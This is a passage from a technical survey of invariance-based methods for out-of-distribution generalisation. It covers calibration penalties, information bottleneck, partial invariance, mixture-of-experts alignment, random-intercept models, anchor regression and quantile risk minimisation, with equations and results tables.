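for every training environment $e$ and every output $p$ that occurs there. A classifier that meets it is invariant, because the mean label at each output is the same everywhere. Wald and colleagues also prove a converse: if a classifier's outputs have the same mean label in every environment, some relabelling of those outputs makes it calibrated in all of them without increasing its squared error in any. The relabelling replaces each output with the mean label of the cases that receive it. Calibration is thus the ideal IRM condition applied to the classifier's own output, in a form that developers can measure with standard tools.

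Calibration in every training environment is a stricter test than scalar IRM because predictions must match the average label at each output value. In the two-bit counterexample, only the invariant predictor and the constant predictor are calibrated in both training environments. As with IRM, only the training loss rules out the constant predictor.

Calibration also allows risks to differ, for instance when one hospital sees more borderline cases. In the regression problem, $X_1$ gives the correct mean of $Y$ in both environments, so a test of the mean accepts the predictor that V-REx rejects. But if labels are binary, and 10% of diagnoses are wrong in one hospital and 25% in another, the same symptom implies a different probability of a positive label in each, so a classifier based on that symptom cannot be calibrated in both.

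### How many environments calibration needs

The main theorem of Wald and colleagues concerns linear classifiers with unlimited data. It applies when label frequencies are the same in every environment and the features are Gaussian given the label. The distribution of the stable features is fixed, while the mean and covariance of the $d_s$ spurious features vary between environments. If there are more than $2d_s$ training environments, then except for special values of their parameters, every linear classifier calibrated in all these environments gives the spurious features zero weight.

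Six spurious features would therefore require 13 environments. Eight are enough in the simpler model that Rosenfeld and colleagues used, where the spurious features are independent and have a common variance. Their result for IRM requires one fewer. Wald and colleagues explain that this is because IRM also minimises risk, which removes one more degree of freedom.

With too few environments, a stricter criterion may not help. The combined spurious feature that Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed for this case already satisfies the ideal criterion. If the spurious features also have the same variance in every environment, the combined feature has the same joint distribution with the label in every training environment. Its risk, its calibration and anything else calculated from it and the label are then the same in all of them. A developer can learn that the feature is spurious only from a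 new environment or from outside knowledge.

The assumption about label frequency matters too. If a disease is twice as common in one hospital as in another, the same X-ray finding implies a higher chance of illness there. Requiring calibration in both hospitals would then rule out using a genuine symptom, unless the classifier also has data on what makes the disease more common, such as smoking.

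### Training, selecting and adjusting models by calibration

To train for calibration, Wald and colleagues add a penalty called Calibration Loss Over Environments (CLOvE). For each example $i$, let $p_i$ be the classifier's confidence in its predicted label, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. With $n_e$ examples in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_f\ \sum_e\Big(R^e(f)+\frac{\lambda}{n_e^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-p_i)(c_j-p_j)\,\kappa(p_i,p_j)\Big),$$

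where $\kappa$ measures how similar two confidences are. Overconfidence on one example can fully offset underconfidence on another only if the two confidences are equal. With unlimited data, the penalty is zero only when confidence matches accuracy at every level in every environment.

In practice the penalty is less strict than this suggests. Wald and colleagues use $\kappa=\exp(-2.5(p_i-p_j)^2)$. Confidence in a binary prediction lies between 0.5 and 1, so $\kappa$ never falls below 0.53, and errors at very different confidences still largely cancel. A penalty of exactly zero guarantees calibration, but a small penalty gives a weaker guarantee.

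Calibration can also help to choose between trained models. Wald and colleagues suggest setting a minimum accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, then picking the model with the lowest average calibration error among those that reach it. To compute this error, they sort predictions into ten bins by confidence and average the difference between confidence and accuracy. They tested this on 300 Colored MNIST networks, 100 trained with each of ERM, IRMv1 and CLOvE. The correlation between calibration error in the training environments and accuracy in the test environment was $-0.92$, compared with $-0.59$ for the IRMv1 penalty. The selection needs no test data, but this evidence comes from Colored MNIST, a task designed to penalise reliance on colour.

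The option that needs the least computation adjusts a trained model's outputs. Isotonic regression fits an increasing function that maps the outputs to better-calibrated probabilities. The usual version pools all the data, while Wald and colleagues' robust version minimises the squared error in the worst training environment. They tested both on WILDS, a collection of datasets with real shifts between environments. The table gives accuracies for models first trained with ERM. In FMoW, models classify land use in satellite images and are scored on the worst unseen region. In Camelyon17, they detect tumours in tissue from an unseen hospital, and in CivilComments, they detect toxic comments across demographic groups.

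| Dataset | Original | Pooled isotonic | Robust isotonic | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| CivilComments | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

The gains are large, but not all of them come from calibrating each environment separately. Pooled calibration did as well as the robust version on Camelyon17 and achieved most of the improvement on CivilComments. Recalibrating with an increasing function also doesn't change how the cases are ranked. In a binary task, it can change accuracy only by moving the cut-off between the two labels, so it cannot stop a network from using a spurious feature.

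CLOvE can do more because it trains new top layers on the network's internal representation. However, those layers learn from validation data that the original model never trained on, and the main results do not include a comparison with the same layers trained on that data without the penalty. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra data. Wald and colleagues describe their theory as a motivation for the method rather than a full justification, and expect it to fail in some cases.

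### Compression when stable features settle the label

In many tasks the stable features determine the label completely. People who label photographs of cows look at the animal, so once its shape is known, the pasture adds no information about the label. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that invariance can be too weak a requirement in such tasks, even in its ideal form.

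Their simplest example has a stable feature $x_1$, equal to 0 or 1, which is also the label. A spurious feature $x_2$ agrees with it more than half the time, at a rate that depends on the environment. Consider classifiers that predict 1 when

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2>\tfrac12(w_1+w_2).$$

Every classifier with $w_1>|w_2|$ makes no errors in any training environment. No classifier can do better, so all of them satisfy the IRM constraint for classification error, and adding environments excludes none of them. Requiring equal risk or calibration does not exclude any either, because every risk is zero and a classifier that is certain and always right is perfectly calibrated. But if $x_2$ can be $-1$ in a new environment, the classifier with $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0.9$ makes an error whenever $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$. Only classifiers with $w_2=0$ avoid errors for every value of $x_2$.

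The remedy, known as the information bottleneck, is to choose the accurate representation that carries the least information. Suppose $x_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and $x_2$ agrees with it 90% of the time. Keeping both features takes about 1.47 bits, while keeping $x_1$ alone takes one bit and still gives perfect accuracy. Keeping $x_2$ alone also takes one bit but causes errors.

However, compression cannot replace invariance. In the original Colored MNIST the labels are noisy, and colour is a single bit that predicts them better than the digit does, so a preference for small, accurate representations would favour colour. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the two requirements by looking for the invariant predictor with the lowest entropy among those whose average risk is below a threshold. The variance of the output sets an upper bound on its entropy and is easier to optimise,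 so they add a term $\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\varphi)$ to the IRMv1 objective, where $\gamma$ is a second penalty weight. Variance is a crude substitute for entropy because a network can reduce it by shrinking its outputs without discarding any feature.

Their main theorem covers two settings. In linear classification where the stable features determine the label up to random noise, minimising entropy gives a predictor that works in every new environment, with or without the invariance constraint, while ERM and IRM fail. This result assumes that the spurious features are linear functions of the stable ones plus independent noise, and that the true boundary leaves a gap between the two classes. In linear regression where the stable features are only partly informative, the invariance constraint is necessary and compression alone fails. The regression result requires more than $2d$ training environments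 for inputs of dimension $d$.

The guarantee for classification also assumes that the stable features take no new values in new environments. Ahuja and colleagues prove that every deterministic algorithm needs this assumption when the training data leave a gap between the classes. More than one boundary fits in the gap, the data don't show which is right, and a new environment may contain cases on which these boundaries disagree.

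They tested the method on two versions of Colored MNIST and two photographic datasets. In the clean version of Colored MNIST, colour does not influence the label once the digit is known.

| Task | ERM | ERM with compression | IRMv1 | IRMv1 with compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, clean version | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Colored MNIST, original | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
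| Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO (photographs of objects) | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The two Colored MNIST rows follow the theory: compression is decisive when the digit determines the label, and the invariance penalty matters more when it does not. Ahuja and colleagues recommend combining the two when developers do not know which situation they face, since in theory the combination works in both. It looks less dependable in their results. Compression alone did better on both photographic datasets. In a simulated cow-and-camel task with three environments, the error rate was 0.42 with ERM and zero with either compression alone or the combination. With six environments, it was 0.02 for compression alone but 0.43 for the combination. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would help on COCO, and accept that their objective inherits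 the known weaknesses of the IRMv1 penalty.

### Extrapolating the gradient penalty

In 2025, Yoshida and Slavakis sought a version of that penalty that would shrink less when a model memorises its training data or when the training environments are similar. They apply the negative weights of risk extrapolation to the penalty itself, so that training also covers exaggerated versions of the differences between environments.

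The IRMv1 penalty does not allow this directly, because it squares an average and so is not linear in the data distribution. Yoshida and Slavakis reverse the order, squaring the gradient for each example and then averaging:

$$J_e(\varphi)=\mathbb{E}_e\Big[\big|\nabla_{w|w=1}\ell(w\cdot\varphi(X),Y)\big|^2\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. This quantity is never smaller than the original penalty. One version of their method, mm-IRMv1, penalises the worst weighted combination of the $J_e$ with negative weights allowed. The other, v-IRMv1, penalises their sum plus a multiple of their variance.

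With this change, errors on different examples can no longer cancel even when they should. If labels are noisy, an invariant predictor is still wrong on some examples, and each of those errors adds to $J_e$. In the two-bit counterexample, $J_e$ is 0.23 in both environments for the invariant predictor but only 0.09 and 0.11 for the false solution. The new term on its own is therefore lower for the false solution. The extrapolation has to reverse that ranking, and in mm-IRMv1 this happens only when the lowest permitted weight is below about $-6.5$.

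On a small regression problem with two similar training environments, mm-IRMv1 reduced the squared error in the causal coefficients from IRMv1's 0.80 to 0.22 in one setting. When the environments were even more alike, the improvement was smaller, from 1.42 to 1.01. On four image datasets, v-IRMv1 raised average test accuracy from 68.2% to 69.3%, and most of the gain came from Colored MNIST, where accuracy rose from 64.7% to 68.1%. The more aggressive mm-IRMv1 averaged 68.0%, which Yoshida and Slavakis attribute to unstable training, since the environment with the largest penalty can change abruptly from one step to the next. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ERM reached 76.7%, higher than every invariance method they tried.

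### A newer defence of the goal

In November 2026, Lopez-Paz defended invariance as a goal without proposing another penalty. He argued that repetition makes a statement probable but not true. If the claim that Berlin is the capital of France appeared often enough in a language model's training data, the model would learn to reproduce it. People would reject it because encyclopedias, teachers and newspapers contradict it. On this view, agreement across independent sources is better evidence of truth than frequency in any one of them.

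He concedes that the evidence for IRM over ERM was limited, and attributes this to the difficult optimisation and to the labels. A class label supplies only a few bits of information per example, so many mechanisms could explain the labels. This explanation also counts against the stricter criteria, because a tighter test on the same labels cannot add information.

Lopez-Paz suggests that language models could do better because their answers include reasoning. He proposes that a model list perspectives that might change the answer to a question, answer from each, and extract what the answers have in common. For a medical question, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers share nothing, the model should decline to answer.

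He reports no experiments. He also notes that requiring agreement across too many perspectives may leave only an empty answer, and that a single model's perspectives are not independent sources. An error present throughout the model's training data would look invariant, so detecting it would require other models, retrieved documents or real-world experiments.

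## The case for invariance within groups of environments

Even the ideal IRM criterion excludes causes of the label whose effect changes between training environments. Requiring invariance only within groups of similar environments could keep these causes, but this is worth doing only if someone can find the right groups and tell which group a new environment belongs to.

### A cause whose effect changes sign

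Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, adapt the regression problem from Arjovsky and colleagues. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, which depends on the environment $e$, and

$$y=x_1+c(e)\,x_2+\varepsilon,\qquad x_3=y+\text{noise of variance }1.$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ also has variance $\sigma^2$, and $c(e)$ is 1 in some environments and $-1$ in others. Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ cause the label, while $x_3$ is an effect of it. No single coefficient on $x_2$ is right in every environment, so IRM drops it along with $x_3$ and predicts $y$ from $x_1$ alone. If the developer first groups the environments by $c(e)$ and applies IRM within each group, the effect of $x_2$ is constant within a group, so IRM keeps it. IRM still drops $x_3$, because the best coefficient on $x_3$ varies with $\sigma^2$.

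Keeping $x_2$ reduces the mean squared error from $2\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2$. But if the developer uses the predictor from the wrong group, the error rises to $5\sigma^2$. Grouping therefore has a lower average error than using $x_1$ alone only if the developer picks the right group more than three-quarters of the time.

A smaller penalty weight would not recover $x_2$. If both signs are equally common and the noise levels match, $x_2$ has no correlation with the label in the pooled data. A linear model trained with ERM gives it a coefficient of zero and relies on $x_3$ instead.

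Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance*, had already compared grouping with a smaller penalty weight in a toy classification problem. It had 24 environments with one input and two classes, and the means of both classes shifted by a fixed amount from each environment to the next. They trained one threshold classifier per group of neighbouring environments. When the environments overlapped heavily, using more groups lowered the average error but made the error rates less equal. With well-separated classes and little overlap, grouping seemed to improve both. Lowering the penalty weight for a single group gave similar trade-offs, but it weakened invariance everywhere. They said they did not know how to choose groups in real data, or how to tell which group a test example belonged to.

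### Partial invariance and its guarantee

The 2023 method, partial invariance (P-IRM), applies the IRM constraint to a chosen group $G$ of training environments:

$$\min_{\varphi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_1}R^e(w\circ\varphi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\varphi)\ \text{ for every } e\in G.$$

In the partitioned version, $\mathcal{E}_1$ is the group itself, so training uses only that group's data. In the conditioned version, $\mathcal{E}_1$ contains every training environment, so the model is trained on all the data but has to be invariant only within the group.

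Choraria and colleagues analyse a model with $n$ independent causes, in which the label is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise. In each environment, the weight of each cause is drawn at random from a finite list. The first cause has only one possible weight, so it is invariant. An oracle reveals whether an environment differs from a chosen reference environment in at most $\delta$ weights, and the environments that pass form the group. The aim is to keep one further cause, which has $k$ possible weights.

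If each of the remaining causes has more than $\alpha k$ possible weights, with $\alpha>1$, and $\delta<(n-2)/2$, then an environment that passes probably shares the reference weight for the cause of interest. The odds are at least

$$p=\frac{(n-1-\delta)\,\alpha}{\delta}$$

to one. For a group of $g$ environments, IRM within the group recovers the cause with probability at least $\big(p/(p+1)\big)^g$.

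With 10 features, a distance limit of 2 and a ratio $\alpha$ of 2, $p$ is 7. The probability is then at least $(7/8)^4$, or about 0.59, for a group of four environments, but the bound falls to about 0.26 for ten. This is awkward because IRM usually needs more environments to exclude spurious features.

The theorem also assumes a training environment in which only the invariant cause and the cause of interest affect the label. The proof needs this environment to be in the group, so at most $\delta$ of the other causes can have an effect in the reference environment. In the example, at least six of the other eight causes must have no effect there.

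Environments that pass the distance test can be very rare. If the cause of interest has two possible weights and the other eight have five each, only about one environment in 1,500 passes. Choraria and colleagues accept that their theory requires an infeasible number of environments. They point out that IRM can find invariances from two environments in practice, and expect the same of P-IRM.

Without an oracle or other side information, the number of possible groupings to search grows exponentially with the number of environments. Twenty environments can be split into two groups in more than half a million ways. Choraria and colleagues also remark that ERM would probably beat both IRM and P-IRM in their simplified setting. Every input in that setting is a cause, so an invariance constraint has nothing spurious to exclude.

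### Experiments with groups chosen from side information

In three of their experiments, Choraria and colleagues chose the groups by date, assuming that recent data resemble future data most closely. The first task was to predict house prices with a linear model, training on houses built from 1910 to 1970 and testing on the next four decades. The second was to classify terms in computer science papers, training on 1980–2009 and testing on 2010–2016. The third was to tell which of two conferences had published a paper, training on 2006–2017 and testing on 2018–2020. Both text tasks used the language model BERT. In the table, "recent" means houses built from 1930, term data from 2000 and conference papers from 2012.

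| Method | House prices, mean squared error | House prices, worst decade | Terms, accuracy | Conference, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, all years | 0.475 | 1.037 | 80.0% | 86.2% |
| ERM, recent years | 0.431 | 0.963 | 80.4% | 87.5% |
| IRM, all years | 0.522 | 1.129 | 79.5% | 84.6% |
| P-IRM, partitioned | 0.427 | 0.873 | 80.7% | 88.2% |
| P-IRM, conditioned | 0.490 | 1.035 | 80.7% | 85.3% |

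P-IRM beat IRM on every task, but most of the improvement in average house-price error came from dropping old houses, since ERM did almost as well on the same recent data. The clearest sign that invariance helped comes from the worst decade, where partitioned P-IRM reduced the error from 0.963 to 0.873. The best result on scientific terms was 81.2%, from the conditioned version with data from 1990, but differences of about a point are hard to interpret with three runs per method.

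The image experiment used MetaShift, a collection of photographs tagged by context, such as "cat on a rug". The task was to distinguish cats from dogs, with dogs on shelves as the test context. Choraria and colleagues measured the distance between contexts by how many photographs the contexts shared, then trained mainly on those closest to the test context. This requires information about the test environment that is normally unavailable in domain generalisation. Over four levels of distance, selecting data this way raised ERM's average accuracy from 62.4% to 68.7%, and P-IRM reached 73.5%. Results varied widely between runs. At a distance of 0.81, IRM trained on all the contexts reached 75.7%, while P-IRM reached 48.7% with the closest contexts alone and 72.7% with some additional data.

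Grouping was less useful when the test data contained the same contexts as the training data but in different proportions. When outdoor cats and indoor dogs made up 12% of the training data, accuracy on the worst combination of animal and setting was 72.2% for ERM and 33.6% for IRM. The best version of P-IRM reached 60.4%, much better than IRM but still worse than ERM.

### Learning the groups during training

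Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, try to learn the groups from data. They match representations within each label, one of the kinds of invariance that Shui and colleagues compared. They prove that if the representation matches for every pair of training environments, it matches globally, meaning that it carries no information about an input's environment once the label is known. The proof is short because distributions that are equal in every pair are all equal.

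A second theorem shows that adding environments cannot increase how much information about the label the best exactly invariant representation contains. The proof compares representations on a fixed data distribution. It does not show that accuracy falls in new environments, because some of the lost information may be spurious.

Nguyen and colleagues use an example with four environments and two features to show that invariance within groups can preserve more information than global invariance. In the first two environments, $X_1$ equals the label and $X_2$ is noise, and in the other two the roles are reversed. A predictor that is given the group can always be right, whereas a globally invariant one must lose some information. If both labels are equally common and the noise is a fair coin taking the values $-1$ and $+1$, the sum $X_1+X_2$ is globally invariant and allows 75% accuracy. The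 inputs then have the same distribution in both groups, so no method that uses only the input can do better when the groups are equally common. Preserving group-specific features helps at test time only if the input carries some information about the group.

Their method, MESSI, gets this clue from a mixture of experts, a model that combines the outputs of several small networks. A shared image encoder produces features, and a router assigns each image a weight for each of six experts. The prediction uses the weighted mixture of the experts' outputs. During training, a penalty brings each expert's features for the same class in different environments closer together. The penalty has the most weight for pairs of environments where the router assigns that expert high weights for images of the class. Further terms encourage confident routing, use of all the experts, and differences between them.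 The router receives no environment labels.

Nguyen and colleagues tested MESSI on PACS, holding out one of the four image styles at a time and choosing models on validation data from the other three. All the models in the table use the same image encoder. GMoE, OMoE and DynMoE are earlier mixture-of-experts models.

| Model | PACS accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 86.2% |
| DynMoE | 85.2% |
| OMoE | 87.1% |
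| GMoE | 87.3% |
| MESSI's architecture, no alignment | 89.1% |
| MESSI's architecture, all pairs aligned equally | 87.1% |
| MESSI | 90.9% |

The comparison within the same architecture is the most informative. Aligning all pairs equally lowered the score by two points, which supports the claim that global invariance can discard useful information. Full MESSI gained 1.8 points over the version without alignment, so more than half of its 4.7-point lead over ERM came from the architecture. Selective alignment without the terms for confident and balanced routing reached only 89.0%, no better than the version without alignment. A control that aligned random pairs adds little because it chose nearly the same pairs as global alignment. Training MESSI took about six times as long as training GMoE.

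Another experiment tested whether adding environments hurts, using a version of Colored MNIST with rotated digits and a fixed total number of training images. As in the original task, flipped labels limited the expected accuracy to about 75%. The comparison method, CORAL, matches the means and covariances of the features across all environments. At a high penalty weight, its accuracy peaked at 67.7% and fell to 59.8% with 17 environments. At a low weight it fell only from 72.0% to 69.4%, so much of CORAL's decline depended on how strongly it enforced the match. MESSI's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 73.5%.

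The weight of MESSI's own alignment penalty matters just as much. Nguyen and colleagues varied it on a single PACS split and measured how well a separate classifier could identify the training environment from the features. Random guessing among the three training environments would be right 33% of the time.

| Penalty weight | Environment identified | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
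| 0.001 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

Target accuracy peaks at a weight of 0.01, where the environment is still easy to identify from the features. At a weight of 10, the features contain almost no information about the environment, but accuracy is close to the 14% expected from guessing among PACS's seven classes.

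The formula for the alignment weights suggests why selective alignment did not prevent this collapse. For each expert and class, the weight on environments $i$ and $j$ is $s(4\rho_i)\,s(4\rho_j)$, where $\rho_i$ is the average share of the class in environment $i$ that the router sends to the expert. If $s$ is the usual logistic function, this weight is 0.25 when the expert receives none of the class from either environment and about 0.96 when it receives all of it from both. Every pair of environments therefore has a positive weight, so by the first theorem, reducing the penalty to zero would make every expert globally invariant. This means MESSI relies on a small weight on the penalty as well as on its groups.

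Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the router may fail to specialise when there are few environments or unbalanced classes, and that the groups it learns may have no clear meaning. They expect simpler methods to use the data more efficiently when a good globally invariant representation exists.

### Modelling the effect of the environment

Hospitals may apply different diagnostic criteria and so label the same X-ray differently. No useful representation can then make the label independent of the hospital. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, propose to estimate the hospital's effect on the label and then average over it. They aim for good average performance in new environments from the same population, rather than protection against the worst one.

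They use a random-intercept model, which adds an unknown shift to all the predictions in an environment. For a binary label,

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid x,e)}{P(Y=0\mid x,e)}=\beta^\top f(x)+\gamma_e,\qquad \gamma_e\sim\mathcal N(0,\tau^2).$$

All environments share the network $f$ and the coefficients $\beta$, while $\gamma_e$ captures, for example, how readily one hospital diagnoses. Training estimates $f$, $\beta$ and the variance $\tau^2$ together. The shift in a new hospital is unknown, so the model averages its prediction over the possible shifts. If $\beta^\top f(x)=2$ and $\tau=1$, the probability of a positive label falls from 88% with no shift to about 84% after averaging. The predicted label doesn't change, because averaging over symmetric shifts never moves a probability across 50%. Any gain in accuracy on binary tasks must therefore come from learning a better $f$.

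Slavutsky and Blei derive a condition for when this should beat invariance. Write $f_{\mathrm{RI}}$ for the random-intercept representation and $f_{\mathrm{inv}}$ for one that makes the label as independent of the environment as possible. Let $I(A;B\mid C)$ be the information that $B$ adds about $A$ when $C$ is already known. The random-intercept representation loses less information about the label exactly when

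$$I(Y;X\mid e,f_{\mathrm{inv}})-I(Y;X\mid e,f_{\mathrm{RI}})\;>\;I(Y;e\mid f_{\mathrm{RI}})-I(Y;e\mid f_{\mathrm{inv}}).$$

The left side is the extra information about the label, given the environment, that the invariant representation discards. The right side is the extra dependence on the environment that the random-intercept representation leaves. Invariance can be nearly optimal when the environment has little direct effect on the label and the input reveals the stable causes. Explicit modelling should do better when the direct effect is large and features tied to the environment still help predict the label.

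The random-intercept model did best in all the experiments, but some are weak tests of this idea. In a simulation with 50 training and 50 test environments, it came close to the lowest possible average risk when the environment only shifted the label. When the environment also changed the effect of the input, the model was further from the optimum but still beat ERM, IRM and V-REx.

In their version of Colored MNIST, the label depends on whether the digit is even and, in one setting, also on colour. Colour has the opposite effect in some test environments. The random-intercept model came closest to the best possible accuracy in every test environment. However, colour never changes which label is more likely, so a classifier that uses only the digit would achieve the best possible accuracy everywhere. The experiment therefore cannot show that keeping colour improves accuracy.

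In four tasks, models predicted whether molecules would be active in laboratory tests, with groups of structurally similar molecules as environments. The random-intercept model reached accuracies of 77.1% to 90.8%, compared with 64.9% to 81.0% for ERM. On two tasks, its accuracy was the same to three decimal places in every repetition, as it would be if the model always predicted the more common label. In one of these, accuracy was 86.6% and the average log loss was 0.425. If 13.4% of the molecules belonged to the rarer class, predicting that constant rate would give a lower loss, about 0.39. These results may reflect less extreme probabilities more than a better representation. The model also had the highest accuracy and lowest log loss on tumour images from unseen hospitals in Camelyon17, which is more direct evidence for the approach.

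A random intercept can represent only a shift that applies equally to all inputs, so it cannot represent the sign change in Choraria and colleagues' example, where the environment reverses the effect of $x_2$. If both signs were equally common, a linear random-intercept model would drop $x_2$ and keep the spurious $x_3$, because $x_3$ helps on average. Slavutsky and Blei leave richer environment effects, such as coefficients that vary between environments, to future work.

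## The case for an adjustable degree of invariance

A developer can train a single predictor, rather than grouping environments, and choose how large a change it should withstand. This lets the predictor keep some useful but unstable information. Full invariance protects against changes of any size, which is often more than an application needs. If the backgrounds of photographs will vary only slightly more in future than they did in training, a predictor that relies on the background a little may do better than one that ignores it.

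Several methods therefore use one parameter to move from the predictor that performs best on average to an invariant one. IRMv1's penalty weight is such a parameter, but a weight of 100, for example, does not correspond to any particular set of future environments. The methods below deliberately relax the invariance requirement, and most tie each setting of their parameter to an explicit class of shifts or a probability of success.

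### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues developed the idea for linear models in *Anchor regression* (2019). Their method needs an extra variable, the anchor, in the training data but not in new data. The anchor influences the other variables without being influenced by them, and could be the hospital, the date or the experimental batch.

Let $P_A$ denote the part of a quantity that a linear function of the anchor $A$ can predict. With all variables centred at zero, anchor regression splits the prediction error into this part and the remainder, and weights the two differently:

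$$b^{\gamma}=\arg\min_b\ \mathbb{E}\big[((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^\top b))^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A(Y-X^\top b))^2\big].$$

If the anchor is the environment's label, the term multiplied by $\gamma$ measures how much the average error differs between environments. It penalises a model that predicts two units too high in one hospital and two too low in another, even if these errors cancel in the pooled data.

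At $\gamma=1$ the terms add up to the mean squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares. As $\gamma$ tends to infinity, it approaches two-stage least squares, a method from economics that predicts $X$ from the anchor and then regresses $Y$ on that prediction. This gives the causal coefficients if the anchor affects $Y$ only through $X$ and moves $X$ in enough different ways. Values of $\gamma$ below 1 suit future shifts smaller than those in training, and $\gamma=0$ removes the anchor's influence. The solution is easy to compute for any $\gamma$ by multiplying the part of the data that the anchor explains by $\sqrt\gamma$ and then running least squares.

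The main theorem gives $\gamma$ its meaning. Suppose that the inputs, the label and any hidden variables follow a linear model, and that the anchor adds a shift $MA$ to them, where $M$ is a fixed matrix. A new environment replaces $MA$ with some other shift $v$. Then for every $b$, the objective above equals

$$\sup_{v\in C^\gamma}\mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big],\qquad C^\gamma=\{v: vv^\top\preceq\gamma\,M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top\},$$

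where $\preceq$ means that the right-hand matrix minus the left-hand one has no negative eigenvalues. Each value of $\gamma$ therefore minimises the worst-case loss over shifts of bounded strength. With a single anchor, $\gamma=4$ protects against shifts up to twice the typical size in training.

### A worked example

In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the anchor $A$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, $H$ is a hidden variable, and $H$, $\varepsilon_X$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ are independent with variance 1:

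$$X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y.$$

The causal coefficient of $X$ is 1. Least squares overestimates it because $H$ raises both $X$ and $Y$. The error of the prediction $bX$ is $(1-b)A+(3-b)H+(1-b)\varepsilon_X+\varepsilon_Y$, so the anchor objective is

$$(3-b)^2+(1+\gamma)(1-b)^2+1,\qquad\text{with its minimum at}\qquad b=\frac{4+\gamma}{2+\gamma}.$$

If a new environment shifts $X$ by a fixed amount $t$ instead of by $A$, the mean squared error is $(3-b)^2+(1+t^2)(1-b)^2+1$. The table gives this error for four values of $\gamma$. Training shifts have size 1, so the $t=1$ column is also the training error.

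| $\gamma$ | Coefficient $b$ | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2.24 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 28.00 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Infinite (causal) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Moving from least squares to the causal coefficient raises the training error by 1.33. Setting $\gamma=5$ raises it by only 0.44, and the resulting predictor beats the causal one for shifts up to about 3.5. Even least squares beats the causal coefficient until the shift exceeds 2, twice the largest shift in training.

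The example also shows the weakness of the approach. The best setting for a shift of size $t$ is exactly $\gamma=t^2$, but we cannot determine $t$ from the training data.

### What the anchor does and does not protect against

Increasing $\gamma$ guards against larger shifts, but only in the directions that the anchor moved the training data. If the anchor changed only the temperature, no value of $\gamma$ protects against a change in humidity that has a different cause.

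The guarantee still holds when the anchor acts directly on the label or on a hidden variable. Two-stage least squares then no longer recovers the causal coefficients, but these may not be the safest choice anyway. In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues where new environments shift the hidden variable, the causal coefficient had a higher error than both least squares and anchor regression with $\gamma=5$, whatever the size of the shift. Causal predictors are robust to interventions on the inputs, but not necessarily to other kinds of change.

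The choice of $\gamma$ makes no difference when the solutions at $\gamma=0$ and at infinity coincide, because all the solutions between them are then the same too. If some linear predictor makes the average error independent of the anchor, this common solution also has the same risk under every shift in the anchor's directions. Robustness to these shifts then does not reduce training accuracy, and a developer can check for this by computing the two extreme solutions.

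Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested the method on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They predicted rentals from the weather, used the date as the anchor, and held out each of five consecutive blocks of time in turn. The best $\gamma$ was about 0.35 for the 5th percentile of the daily error and about 2 for the 90th. With the best setting, the 90th percentile was about 10% lower than with least squares. This gain is slightly overstated because $\gamma$ was chosen for its performance on the held-out days.

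### Choosing a probability instead of a shift size

Few developers know how large a future shift will be, but they may know how often they can tolerate a failure. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, build their criterion on this second quantity. They assume that training and test environments are independent draws from one distribution over environments. A predictor's risk then varies at random from one environment to the next, and its values form the predictor's risk distribution. Quantile risk minimisation looks for the predictor with the lowest $\alpha$-quantile:

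$$\min_{f,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_e\big(R^e(f)\le t\big)\ge\alpha.$$

At $\alpha=0.9$, for example, the aim is to minimise the risk level that the predictor does not exceed in 90% of environments. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ minimises the median risk, and $\alpha=1$ minimises the worst-case risk, excluding environments with probability zero.

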